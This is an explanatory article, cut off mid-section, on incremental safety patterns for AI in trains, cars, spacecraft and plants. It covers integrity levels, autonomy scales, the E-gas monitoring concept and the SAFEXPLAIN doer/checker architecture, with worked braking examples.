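# Incremental safety patterns for AI software in critical systems, from assisted to autonomous operation

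## Safety-critical software, AI components and safety patterns

Incremental safety patterns are a method for using AI in machines that can hurt people, such as trains, cars, aircraft and industrial plants. A safety pattern is a reusable arrangement of components and checks that keeps a system safe against a specified kind of failure. The patterns are incremental because each one adds protections to the last as the AI takes over more of the safety task. At first the AI only informs a person, then it acts within limits that conventional software enforces, and finally it carries out the safety function itself. The European research project SAFEXPLAIN built a reference architecture around three such patterns. Most of the vocabulary is older and comes from ordinary safety engineering, which developed around hand-written software.

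### How conventional safety engineering works

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. No such system is perfectly safe, so engineers assess its risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. They call the system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of the same aircraft having different tolerable risks in commercial and military service.

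Safety engineering starts from hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Engineers list them, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide what the system needs to prevent or reduce it. A function that prevents or reduces a hazard is called a safety function. Braking for an obstacle is a safety function, but holding a comfortable cruising speed is not.

Each safety function then gets an integrity level, a graded requirement on how dependable it must be. IEC 61508, the general standard on which the car standard ISO 26262 and the railway standards build, defines safety integrity levels (SILs) from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Traffic lights at a junction might need SIL 1, and fly-by-wire flight controls SIL 4. Cars have their own scale, ASIL A to D. For the most critical systems, the tolerated rate of dangerous failures is around 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or roughly one in 114,000 years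 (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*). *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites expert estimates that going from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double development costs. This gives designers a strong reason to keep complicated functions at a low level and assign the high-integrity requirements to a simple component.

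Engineers often draw design and verification as a V, with requirements going down the left arm from the whole system to its parts, and tests going up the right arm from the parts to the whole system. A spare channel helps against random hardware errors, such as a bit flipping in memory. Systematic errors are mistakes in design or code that are present in every copy, so engineers defend against them with a strict process of reviews, analysis and tests against written requirements. The result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

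Much of the design depends on whether the system can reach a safe state after a fault, meaning a condition in which the hazard is under control, such as a train at a standstill. A fail-safe system goes to its safe state when a fault occurs. For example, railway signals turn to "stop" when they detect a failure. An aircraft in mid-flight has no safe state within reach, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep the essential function running despite the fault. Designers also specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work and outside which the safety case no longer applies. For a driver-assistance system, these conditions might be motorways, daylight and good weather.

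### Where a neural network fits badly

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the established principles, including the search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, but that the methods need supplementing. The problems start with the specification. An engineer can write down when a speed controller must brake, but nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what it means for a person to be on the track. Developers instead collect images, label them, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels.

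The data are then the specification, and as the National Academies point out, it is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. Safety depends on the network interpolating sensibly between the examples, which it may not do. One classifier meant to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a shortcut that could easily score well on ordinary test photographs. Labelling mistakes do similar damage, since a missing box around a pedestrian becomes part of what the network is trained to reproduce. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) examines the track detector of a driverless regional train and treats inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness as especially critical for it.

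Error rates are a second difficulty. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues compare the 10⁻⁹ figure with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for general AI. The two numbers are in different units, but an example shows the gap. A detector that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 99% accuracy 360 of them are wrong. Most of those errors will be harmless, and combining successive images will remove many, but the rate of dangerous failures will still be far above one in a billion hours.

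Engineers can also try to prove that a network is correct, but such proofs cover only narrow properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round of the field's annual competition. In a typical task, a tool receives an image classifier, one input image and a small threshold. Within a time limit, it must either prove that no change to the image below the threshold alters the classification, or produce a change that does. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. Even with faster tools, a proof about small changes to one photograph would not cover a person in a posture that no photograph contained, and no one knows how to state "there is a car in this image" as a formal property. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, but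 *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) points out that testing cannot feasibly provide all the assurance a safety-critical system needs.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A neural network can also be wrong when nothing has broken. It can miss a person in dark clothing against a dark embankment even though the camera works, the processor computes correctly and the code matches the design.

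The usual terms for failure fit this awkwardly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses common definitions: an error is a wrong system state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, and a failure is the system's inability to perform a required function within its limits. It also warns that standards use these words inconsistently. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and the 2021 ISO draft of its companion standard, ISO 21448, states that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. ISO 26262 therefore offers little guidance when a function works as its designers intended but the result is still dangerous.

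ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that case. It concerns hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or components that perform too poorly for the task. An insufficiency usually does no harm until a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition in a scenario, starts a hazardous reaction. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an automated car drives past parked vehicles and cannot predict what pedestrians hidden behind them will do. The gap is that the specification does not describe hidden areas as part of the operational design domain, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian standing in one. If the car uses machine learning for perception, part of the remedy is a data requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

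The two categories overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns degraded hardware and firmware crashes mainly to ISO 26262. It uses ISO 21448 for cases where fog or multipath reflections expose the limits of a fault-free sensor. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both standards. According to the 2021 draft, functional insufficiencies could even be read as systematic faults.

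The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Using two identical computers protects against a flipped bit in one of them, but two identical networks given the same image will miss the same person. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent channels together. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) illustrates the difference with a fault tree for an emergency braking system. A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine into a hazard. Following recommended practice, the tree leaves out logic errors in the conventional software, but it includes insufficient performance of the machine-learnt sign detector as a separate event with a probability budget, much as it would include a part that wears out. ISO 21448 formally covers only road vehicles, but a camera on a locomotive has the same problem.

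### What a safety pattern does

Engineers began cataloguing safety patterns long before they had to protect systems against neural network errors. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki describe a pattern as a set of components added to the function it protects, and rules for where those components must run. In the doer/checker pattern, one component does the work while another watches it and triggers a safe reaction. This pattern is attractive for both economic and technical reasons, because a high-integrity checker allows a low-integrity doer to carry a high-integrity function. In a 2-of-2 pair, two channels run only as long as they agree.

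The faults a safety pattern protects against depend on small details of its design. A checker that shares a processor core with its doer can catch systematic faults in the doer, but a hardware fault in the core may disable both. Running the checker on another core protects against hardware faults too.

The railways have a good example without any AI. In the European Train Control System (ETCS) the driver is the doer and an on-board computer is the checker. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the mechanism:

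1. Trackside equipment sends the train a target, which is a place where it must stop or slow down.
2. From the train's guaranteed emergency deceleration and the slope of the line, the computer works out a curve of speed against distance that ends at the target.
3. Several times a second it calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on now, using worst-case assumptions about speed measurement and the time the brake needs to build up.
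4. The driver sees an indication to brake, and then a warning if the train goes too fast.
5. If the train reaches the last point at which the emergency brake can still keep it within the curve, the computer bypasses the driver and commands the brake.

The agency calls this a parachute. The on-board equipment's tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour covers only failures to command the brakes when it should, not failures of the brakes themselves. The pattern needs no assumptions about how well the driver keeps to the limits. But it gives no protection against hitting a person who has climbed a fence onto the line, because the targets from the trackside contain no such information. The railway relies on the driver to see that person.

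### Making AI safe and using AI safely

The checker in that arrangement still works if an AI replaces the driver, which is the core of the distinction Winther and Fredriksen draw between safe AI and the safe use of AI. To make an AI safe, developers need evidence about the network itself. Using it safely means arranging the rest of the system so that the network's errors cannot cause harm, so the evidence concerns the architecture and the conventional parts.

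The main example is a plant with an existing controller and a separate, already assured safety function. The owners add an AI controller and a monitor, which selects whether the AI or the old controller commands the plant in the next control cycle. The safety argument hardly changes, since the owners only have to show that the additions cannot interfere with the safety function. An AI controller that performs badly would trip the plant too often, which would be inconvenient and expensive but would be a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

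Without a separate safety function, the plant's owners have more to prove. They must show that the monitor detects in time when the plant leaves its bounds, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can prevent that recovery. This is true even if the AI is the same as in the plant with a separate safety function. The central idea behind incremental safety patterns is that the more a hazard depends on the AI, the more the surrounding pattern must guarantee.

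Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that a monitor that discards every output its rules do not accept will also discard outputs that are better than the rules allow. A more serious limit is probably that the approach needs a conventional function that can provide the protection. They argue that one is often available, and suggest lidar or radar with simple rules for collision avoidance in cars. This is harder to believe for an open railway line. *RailGoerl24* (2025) describes watching the track as the task that stands in the way of driverless main-line trains, and predicts that developers will use machine learning to detect people. Conventional software can check a speed against a limit, but checking that the track is clear is much closer to the problem the AI component was meant to solve.

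### A train and an obstacle

The levels are easier to compare using one example, a passenger train travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) with a camera and a neural network to detect obstacles ahead. The train brakes at a constant 0.7 m/s². Both figures are illustrative. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. This gives about 794 m, and stopping takes about 48 seconds.

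The deceleration is modest but plausible. In a worked example from the European Railway Agency, a three-coach train travelling at 160 km/h on wet rails and a 1% downhill slope needs 2,107 m to stop after the first indication. Excluding the distance covered in the 13 seconds allowed for the driver and the 3.5 seconds in which the brake builds up, the train stops in about 1,370 m, equivalent to a steady 0.72 m/s². The simple formula leaves out the build-up time, which would add 117 m at 120 km/h.

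Human drivers cannot detect a person that far away. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects field measurements in which drivers detected a person at about 240 m in daylight and at less than 60 m at night. Even if the train began braking immediately at 240 m, it would still be travelling at about 100 km/h when it reached the person. To stop within that distance, it could travel no faster than about 66 km/h. This is consistent with accident data from one European region, where drivers could avoid an estimated 28% of collisions in good visibility (with a wide margin of error, from 16 to 40%) and 12% across all conditions.

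Tagiew and Balaji also don't expect any vision system to be 100% accurate, but European approval rules allow a system to be compared with the driver it replaces. The train, its speed and its brakes can stay the same at every level of autonomy, while only the detector's role changes. That role matters a great deal even when the detector only assists the driver. If it reports a person at 794 m and the driver waits to see the person before braking, the train travels another 554 m in about 17 seconds and can no longer stop in time.

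## How levels of AI autonomy are defined

Suppose the train from the last example has a driver in the cab and a neural network that monitors the track. If the network only shows a warning, the driver decides whether to brake. If engineers connect the network to the brakes, it can stop the train before the driver sees anything. The driver's duties and the train's official grade of automation are the same in both cases, but an error by the network has quite different consequences.

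Some scales of autonomy grade how much a person still does, and others grade how heavily safety depends on the AI's output. Levels on the two kinds of scale tend to rise together, which is probably why people often treat them as one. The choice of safety pattern depends mainly on how heavily safety relies on the AI's output.

### How much a person still does

The best-known scale is SAE J3016, a classification of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. The 2021 edition has six levels:

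- Level 0: the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or intervene briefly.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system does both, but the driver watches the road and must be ready to correct it at any moment.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, and a person must take over when it requests this.
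- Level 4: the system also handles its own failures within that domain, for example by stopping somewhere safe, so it needs no person as a fallback.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

The largest change is between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road from the driver. The levels apply to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town.

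Railways use four grades of automation, GoA 1 to GoA 4, which Zeller (2025) describes in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote on a German project for driverless regional trains. At GoA 1, the driver drives and a protection system supervises. At GoA 2, the train drives itself once the driver has started it, but the driver still watches for obstacles and handles emergencies. At GoA 3 there is no driver, and at GoA 4 the train needs no staff on board. From GoA 3 upwards, the railway therefore needs another way to keep the track clear or detect obstacles on it.

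That other way need not involve AI. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, before neural networks could reliably recognise a person in a video. According to *Safety First* (Lauthier, 2026), driverless systems already carry 25 million passengers a day, and the metros among them run on track protected from intruders. Main lines have level crossings and track that the public can reach, and Zeller assumes that only machine learning can detect obstacles there. A driverless train has the same grade on either kind of line, although only the main line needs AI to detect a person on the track.

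The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale specifically for AI, set out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Level 1 AI assists a person by improving the information they have (1A) or supporting their decisions (1B). At Level 2 the person and the AI work as a team. The AI carries out tasks under the person's direction at 2A, while at 2B the two share a goal and can reallocate tasks as the situation changes. At Level 3 the AI decides and acts by itself, with a person who steps in only after an alert (3A) or with no human supervision (3B). EASA considers both the AI level and the criticality of the function when it decides how much assurance to require, so aviation already treats the two as partly separate.

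*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes of oversight for AI in power grids, water networks and other critical infrastructure. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the AI cannot take a high-impact action until a person approves it. In the human-on-the-loop mode, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. In the human-out-of-the-loop mode, the AI operates without routine human involvement, under predefined constraints and fallbacks. In the human-in-command mode, people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works within them. An operator can switch between modes or use several at once for different functions.

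These labels are not settled. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) describe a researcher who approves or rejects an AI's predictions in a clinical trial as an example of human-in-command, but this looks more like what Sharma and Pursiainen call human-in-the-loop. The two papers disagree more substantially about how to choose the mode of oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić match human involvement to the risk, and recommend on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems. Sharma and Pursiainen would let an AI act alone to stop a cascading failure in a power grid because a person would be too slow, even though the task is not low-risk. When the time available determines the mode of oversight, the mode gives little indication of how much harm an error could do.

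### How much safety depends on the AI's output

The most detailed scale of this kind comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. It grades applications by usage level:

- A1: the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- A2: the AI is part of such a system but makes no automatic decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
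- B1 and B2: developers use the AI only while building the system. B1 applies if the resulting function can make decisions automatically, and B2 if it cannot.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function, and segregation prevents it from having any effect on it.

A second axis classifies the technology by whether it can meet existing functional safety standards. Class I technology can meet them as it is. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer sets by hand would probably qualify. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers know of additional methods that close the gap. For Class III technology, no known set of methods is enough. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model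 is more likely to be in Class II or III.

Under TR 5469, a Class II component at levels A1 to C must meet extra requirements on top of the existing standards, and a Class III component at those levels has no recognised route. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may continue to learn during operation. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to argue that their system belongs at level D.

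Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe a system that helps operators refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. When hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, built on conventional logic, closes the valves if the hydrogen concentration reaches the lower flammability limit. Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D because it cannot interfere with the shutdown.

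TR 5469 arguably points to level C instead. Its own example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and avoiding emergency shutdowns is the purpose of the hydrogen forecasts. The effect on risk is easy to work out with illustrative numbers. Suppose the plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and the shutdown fails one time in 100. The expected rate of uncontrolled leaks is then

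1 demand per year × 0.01 failures per demand = 0.01 per year, or one in 100 years.

If the forecasts let operators prevent four out of five of those demands, the rate falls to one in 500 years. If wrong forecasts reassure operators so often that the number of demands doubles, the rate rises to one in 50 years. The shutdown works equally well in all three cases. Level D fairly describes the segregation but leaves out the forecasts' effect on the number of demands. The choice of level matters in practice because, if the model turned out to be Class III technology, it would have an accepted route at level D but none at level C.

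KAN, a German commission that deals with occupational safety in standards, found a more general weakness in a draft of TR 5469. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, it objects that the usage levels do not account for the actual risk of the whole system and its application. An AI that stops a small conveyor belt and one that stops a steel press could both be at A1. Integrity levels partly fill this gap because engineers derive them from the hazard.

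TR 5469 offers its scheme as an example and sets no binding requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part is planned to cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI.

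The SAFEXPLAIN project uses a simpler scale of three roles for machine learning, described in the report on its first 18 months, CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*. The software can provide complementary safety-related information, intervene in the management of safety, or implement the safety function itself. On the example train, a detector in the first role would warn the driver. In the second, it might request a lower speed, which conventional software could accept or refuse. In the third, it would be responsible for stopping the train for a person on the track. The second role is the hardest to define, since an intervention could be anything from a suggested speed limit to a full brake command.

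### Comparing the scales

The scales are easier to compare using the three stages of incremental safety patterns: assisted, bounded and autonomous operation. In assisted operation, a person or conventional software makes the decision. In bounded operation, independent conventional software can limit or override the AI. In autonomous operation, the AI carries out a safety function and the design does not rely on a person to intervene in time. The table shows the closest match for each scale.

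| Scale | Assisted | Bounded | Autonomous | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Level 0, warnings only | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 to 5 | Emergency braking acts by itself at Level 0. At Levels 1 and 2, the only check on the system may be the driver. |
| Rail grades of automation | GoA 1 and 2, with AI as an adviser | No equivalent | GoA 3 and 4, if AI detects obstacles | A metro at GoA 4 may have no AI in any safety function. |
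| EASA AI levels | 1A and 1B | 2A and 2B | 3A and 3B | At Level 2, the limit on the AI is a person's authority, not conventional software. |
| Oversight modes (Sharma and Pursiainen) | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop | Human-in-command fits all three columns. |
| TR 5469 usage levels | D, sometimes C | C | A1 | An AI inside a safety function is at A1 even if conventional software limits it. A2 and B have no column. |
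| SAFEXPLAIN roles | Complementary information | Intervenes in safety management | Implements the safety function | People may come to rely on information that was meant to be complementary. |

The bounded column has the weakest matches. Scales that measure the person's role have no category for a conventional checker, because in them, only a human can limit the machine. SAE Level 3 is also hard to place, because a person must take over on request but doesn't have to watch the road until then. If the system misses a hazard, there is no human backup.

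### Where the person's role and the AI's role diverge

Automatic emergency braking shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 20.8 m and reaches the pedestrian before touching the brake. A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds covers 4.2 m, then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after another 12.1 m, nearly 4 m short of the pedestrian.

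A car whose only automation is emergency braking is at Level 0 under J3016, because the standard counts only sustained automation of driving, not brief interventions. But if a neural network detects a pedestrian and triggers the brakes, it implements a safety function that no person could perform in time. The car operates autonomously for that function, even though a person does all of the driving.

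Dependence on the AI differs between the two kinds of error. If the network misses the pedestrian, the result is no worse than in a car without the system, as long as drivers do not become less careful because they have it. If the network brakes hard for a shadow on a busy motorway, it creates a new hazard, and the driver may not have time to prevent a rear-end collision. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists certain types of unwanted deceleration among the hazards that receive ASIL D, the highest integrity level for cars. A vehicle at the bottom of the autonomy scale can therefore contain a function with an ASIL D hazard.

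Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm also describe a Level 2 hands-off driving feature, which lets the driver release the steering wheel on roads that an AI perception system determines are suitable. If the system wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The company's hazard analysis gave this event no ASIL, only the rating "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough, because the driver remains responsible at Level 2. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injuries (severity S2) and that drivers could normally, but not always, control it (controllability C2).

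The driver's assumed role affects the ASIL assigned to a hazard. ISO 26262 determines the ASIL from severity, controllability and exposure, meaning how often the situation arises. For an S2 hazard with high exposure, the rating is ASIL B if drivers can normally control the event and ASIL C if control is difficult or impossible. With low exposure, the ratings are QM and ASIL A, respectively. Assuming an attentive driver thus lowers the requirement by one step, which is reasonable if the driver is attentive but harder to justify for a feature that invites people to take their hands off the wheel. Controllability should depend on how quickly the driver can grab the wheel, which formal responsibility does not change.

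The opposite divergence is common on railways. An unattended metro leaves almost nothing for a person on board to do, but conventional train protection and a fenced track can provide its safety. Lauthier similarly recommends giving new AI functions an advisory role beside a train protection system certified to SIL 4. A railway could use AI this way to optimise acceleration at GoA 4, and the safety argument would not depend on the quality of the AI's advice.

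### Objections to numbered levels

A long-standing criticism of numbered levels is that they imply a progression. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy, partly because people read them as successive stages of difficulty and assume that a vehicle operates at only one of them. A single level can't describe a drone that flies its route unaided, needs approval to change it, and leaves the interpretation of its images entirely to an analyst.

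*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes a finer division, grading automation separately for four kinds of task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This describes the two versions of the example train much better than a grade of automation does. In both versions the detector acquires and analyses information, but they differ in who chooses to brake and who applies the brakes.

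Scales based on the person's role can also wrongly suggest that more human involvement is always safer. TR 5469 gives a counterexample in which an automated car slows down for black ice. The driver has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car slowed down, and takes control. This lowers the level of automation and makes the situation more dangerous.

J3016 accepts part of this criticism by stating that its numbers do not imply an order of merit or deployment. Sharma and Pursiainen also accept part of it, describing their modes as ideal types that real systems combine. But regulators still need categories, because rules about what a driver may do behind the wheel need a boundary. The one between Levels 2 and 3 is useful because it determines whether the driver has to watch the road. Designers need categories too, since many design choices are discrete, such as whether an independent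 channel can override the AI.

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by classifying each function separately and recording the person's role alongside the AI's. Lane keeping, emergency braking and route planning in the same car can then have different safety patterns. The levels can still give the impression of a single path, and incremental patterns may even strengthen it because each one builds on the last. However, functions can share components without passing through every level or reaching the highest one.

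## The reference architecture and its three incremental patterns

The SAFEXPLAIN project set out to share components systematically between levels. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the project, which ran from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2025, according to AIODP, a European platform for AI research. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the six partners listed in AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*. The research centre IKERLAN contributed expertise in functional safety, and the research institute RISE contributed expertise in AI. The companies NavInfo Europe and AIKO supplied a car and a spacecraft as test cases. The sixth partner, exida development, specialises in functional safety.

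The project aims listed on CORDIS include "alternative and increasingly complex" safety patterns for different uses of deep learning. The 2023 overview paper, *SAFEXPLAIN*, combines these patterns with methods for explaining whether a prediction can be trusted, software libraries that meet safety requirements, and ways to make the computer's timing more predictable.

Agirre, Yarza, Abella and their colleagues published the resulting architecture in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in 2025. It is a modular reference architecture for "embodied" AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. They apply it to three incremental safety patterns on a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer with ordinary processor cores (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU) on one chip. The architecture aligns with TR 5469 and with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles.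 Its inspiration comes from the accelerator pedal and predates both documents.

### The E-gas concept

E-gas is a German name for an electronic accelerator. In older cars a cable connected the pedal to the throttle. In newer ones a computer reads the pedal and sets the throttle, so a software error or a damaged processor could make the car accelerate by itself. A working group of German carmakers agreed on a standard way to prevent this, with three levels:

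- Level 1 performs the function. It converts the pedal position and other inputs into commands for the throttle, fuel and ignition.
- Level 2 checks the function. It calculates the highest torque that the pedal position justifies and estimates the torque that the engine is producing. If the engine keeps producing more than the pedal justifies, Level 2 limits it.
- Level 3 checks the computer. A separate monitoring chip sends test questions to the main processor and disables the throttle if an answer is wrong or arrives at the wrong time.

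Suppose a driver's foot rests lightly on the pedal, which justifies at most 60 newton-metres of torque, and an error in Level 1 produces 200. Level 2 compares the two values and cuts the engine back, without having to find the error or repeat the calculations for ignition timing and fuel. This comparison takes far less code than engine control does, so engineers can develop it to a higher integrity level at a reasonable cost.

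However, Level 2 normally runs on the same processor as Level 1, so the concept needs a third level to catch faults in that processor. The chip that sends the questions has to be separate from the processor.

### From torque to neural networks

In an AI system, the neural network would take the place of Level 1, a supervision component that of Level 2, and diagnostics that of Level 3. This mapping is inferred, but it fits the project's Core Demo, a small demonstrator of the architecture. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the demo as a skeleton of replaceable blocks for inference (running a trained network on a new input), supervision and diagnostics, among others.

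Level 2 is the hardest to carry over, because a camera image gives no simple limit comparable to the one that pedal position gives for torque. The project's approach is to check whether the network's prediction deserves trust. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists three things that can go wrong:

- The input differs from the training data, as when a dog walks into view of a system that has only learned to identify people.
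- The input resembles the training data, but the model still cannot make a trustworthy prediction from it.
- The input contains too little information, for example because two objects overlap.

These checks are weaker than the torque check in E-gas, which tests the output itself against a limit. The trust checks test only whether the conditions for a good output are present, so an image can pass all three and the network can still miss the person in it. Some AI outputs allow a check closer to the torque check. When one spacecraft approaches another at a few centimetres per second, the distance between them cannot change by several metres from one image to the next, so simple software can reject an estimate that jumps that far.

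Level 3 carries over more easily. Engineers could store a test image with the exact output the network should produce for it, then run the image through the network at regular intervals and compare the outputs. If a memory fault has changed one of the network's parameters, the output may change too. The test only reveals damage that affects the output for that image, so a checksum over all the stored parameters would be a useful addition.

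### One image through the building blocks

The example train shows how the blocks could work together. Its camera takes ten images a second, and at 120 km/h the train covers 3.3 m between images. One image, taken at dusk, contains a person at the edge of the track.

1. Diagnostics check the image before the network receives it. Its time stamp must be recent, and its contents must differ slightly from those of the previous image. A frozen camera would otherwise keep delivering a picture of an empty track.
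2. The inference block runs the network, which marks a possible person and gives the detection a score.
3. The supervision block applies the trust checks. Dusk is within the training data, but the person overlaps with a signal post, so the block marks the result as uncertain.
4. Diagnostics check that the network finished in time and that the hardware reported no errors.
5. A decision block combines these results. It can report an obstacle, a clear track or no reliable answer.
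6. If there is no reliable answer for several images in a row, a fallback takes over. Waiting for three images would cost the train about 10 m.

Unlike a bare detector, this arrangement can report that it has no reliable answer. A bare detector may detect nothing both when the track is empty and when mud covers the lens. Supervision and diagnostics turn some of those silent errors into a signal that conventional software can act on, but they also produce false alarms. If supervision wrongly rejected one image in 100 at random, it would do so 360 times an hour, but it would reject three in a row only once in a million tries, or about once every 28 hours. Real rejections cluster, because successive images show the same dusk and the same signal post, so three in a row would happen more often than that.

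### What each pattern adds

AIKO built its spacecraft system to "Safety Pattern 2", with redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. A network uses camera images to estimate the position and orientation of another satellite during an approach, and a safety control module continuously assesses whether docking is feasible. According to insideHPC, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center said that AI partly affects decisions in this case but does not determine them alone.

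Together, these two descriptions suggest that Pattern 2 corresponds to the middle of SAFEXPLAIN's three roles for AI, in which the AI intervenes in the management of safety. Pattern 1 would then correspond to supplying complementary information, and Pattern 3 to implementing the safety function. This is a fairly safe inference, since CORDIS reports that the project devised architectures for those three roles.

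The table applies the three roles to the example train to illustrate what could stay the same and what would have to change. This allocation does not come from Agirre and colleagues.

| Block | AI informs the driver | AI acts within limits | AI carries out the safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | One network | The same network | The same network and a second, different channel |
| Supervision | Marks doubtful detections on the display | Rejects doubtful requests | Treats doubt as a possible obstacle |
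| Diagnostics | Show the driver that the detector is unavailable | Disconnect the AI from the speed control | Switch to the other channel or brake |
| Decision | The driver | Conventional software accepts or refuses a lower speed | Conventional software combines the channels and commands the brake |
| Fallback | The driver, who was watching the track anyway | Conventional speed limits and the driver | A stop, or a slow approach on the remaining channel |

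A frozen camera requires the same diagnostic check in all three columns, but the reaction differs. When the AI only informs the driver, a message on the display may be enough, as long as the driver does not mistake a blank screen for a clear track. When no driver is watching, the system has to slow or stop the train.

The project has good evidence that the same skeleton can be reused across domains. The Core Demo applied it to small examples from space, automotive and rail, which the partners presented in a June 2025 webinar, HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025). Moving a block from one pattern to the next is harder because the demands on it grow. Software that checks for frozen images may need only ordinary quality management while it controls a message on a screen. Once the same check has to trigger the brakes, it takes on the integrity level of the braking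 function. The code may not change, but the developers will need more reviews, tests and records to justify it. Building the check to the higher level from the start would avoid that work later, but the extra effort would be wasted if the AI never gets beyond an advisory role.

Matching patterns to roles also leaves some design choices open. CORDIS describes the three roles as integrity levels, but a role does not determine how severe the hazard is, an objection KAN also raised to the usage levels in TR 5469. A role also does not determine whether the system can be fail-safe or must be fail-operational. The original plan called for patterns to cover different levels of criticality and fault tolerance as well as different uses of AI, which is hard to express in a single series of three.

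Even in the docking case, the AI's role depends on how the safety control module gets the distance to the other satellite. If the module measures the distance itself, it can catch a wrong estimate from the network, which limits the AI's influence. If it relies on the network's estimate, it can stop the approach when diagnostics report a problem, but a plausible wrong estimate could still guide the spacecraft. The AI would then be closer to the third role, regardless of the pattern's number.

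### What a shared chip must guarantee

On a Jetson Orin, the network and its supervisor may share memory, a power supply and a clock, even though a block diagram shows them as separate boxes. Developers could put them on separate computers, but many autonomous machines have strict limits on size, weight and power (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). On a single chip, the pattern works only if the hardware and its basic software keep the network and supervisor separate, finish critical work in time and detect hardware faults.

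#### Separation between components

Separation prevents an error in the AI software from overwriting the supervisor's memory or taking over its processing time. Such errors are fairly likely because the software around a neural network usually runs on Linux and includes large frameworks with many third-party libraries, which were not written to safety standards.

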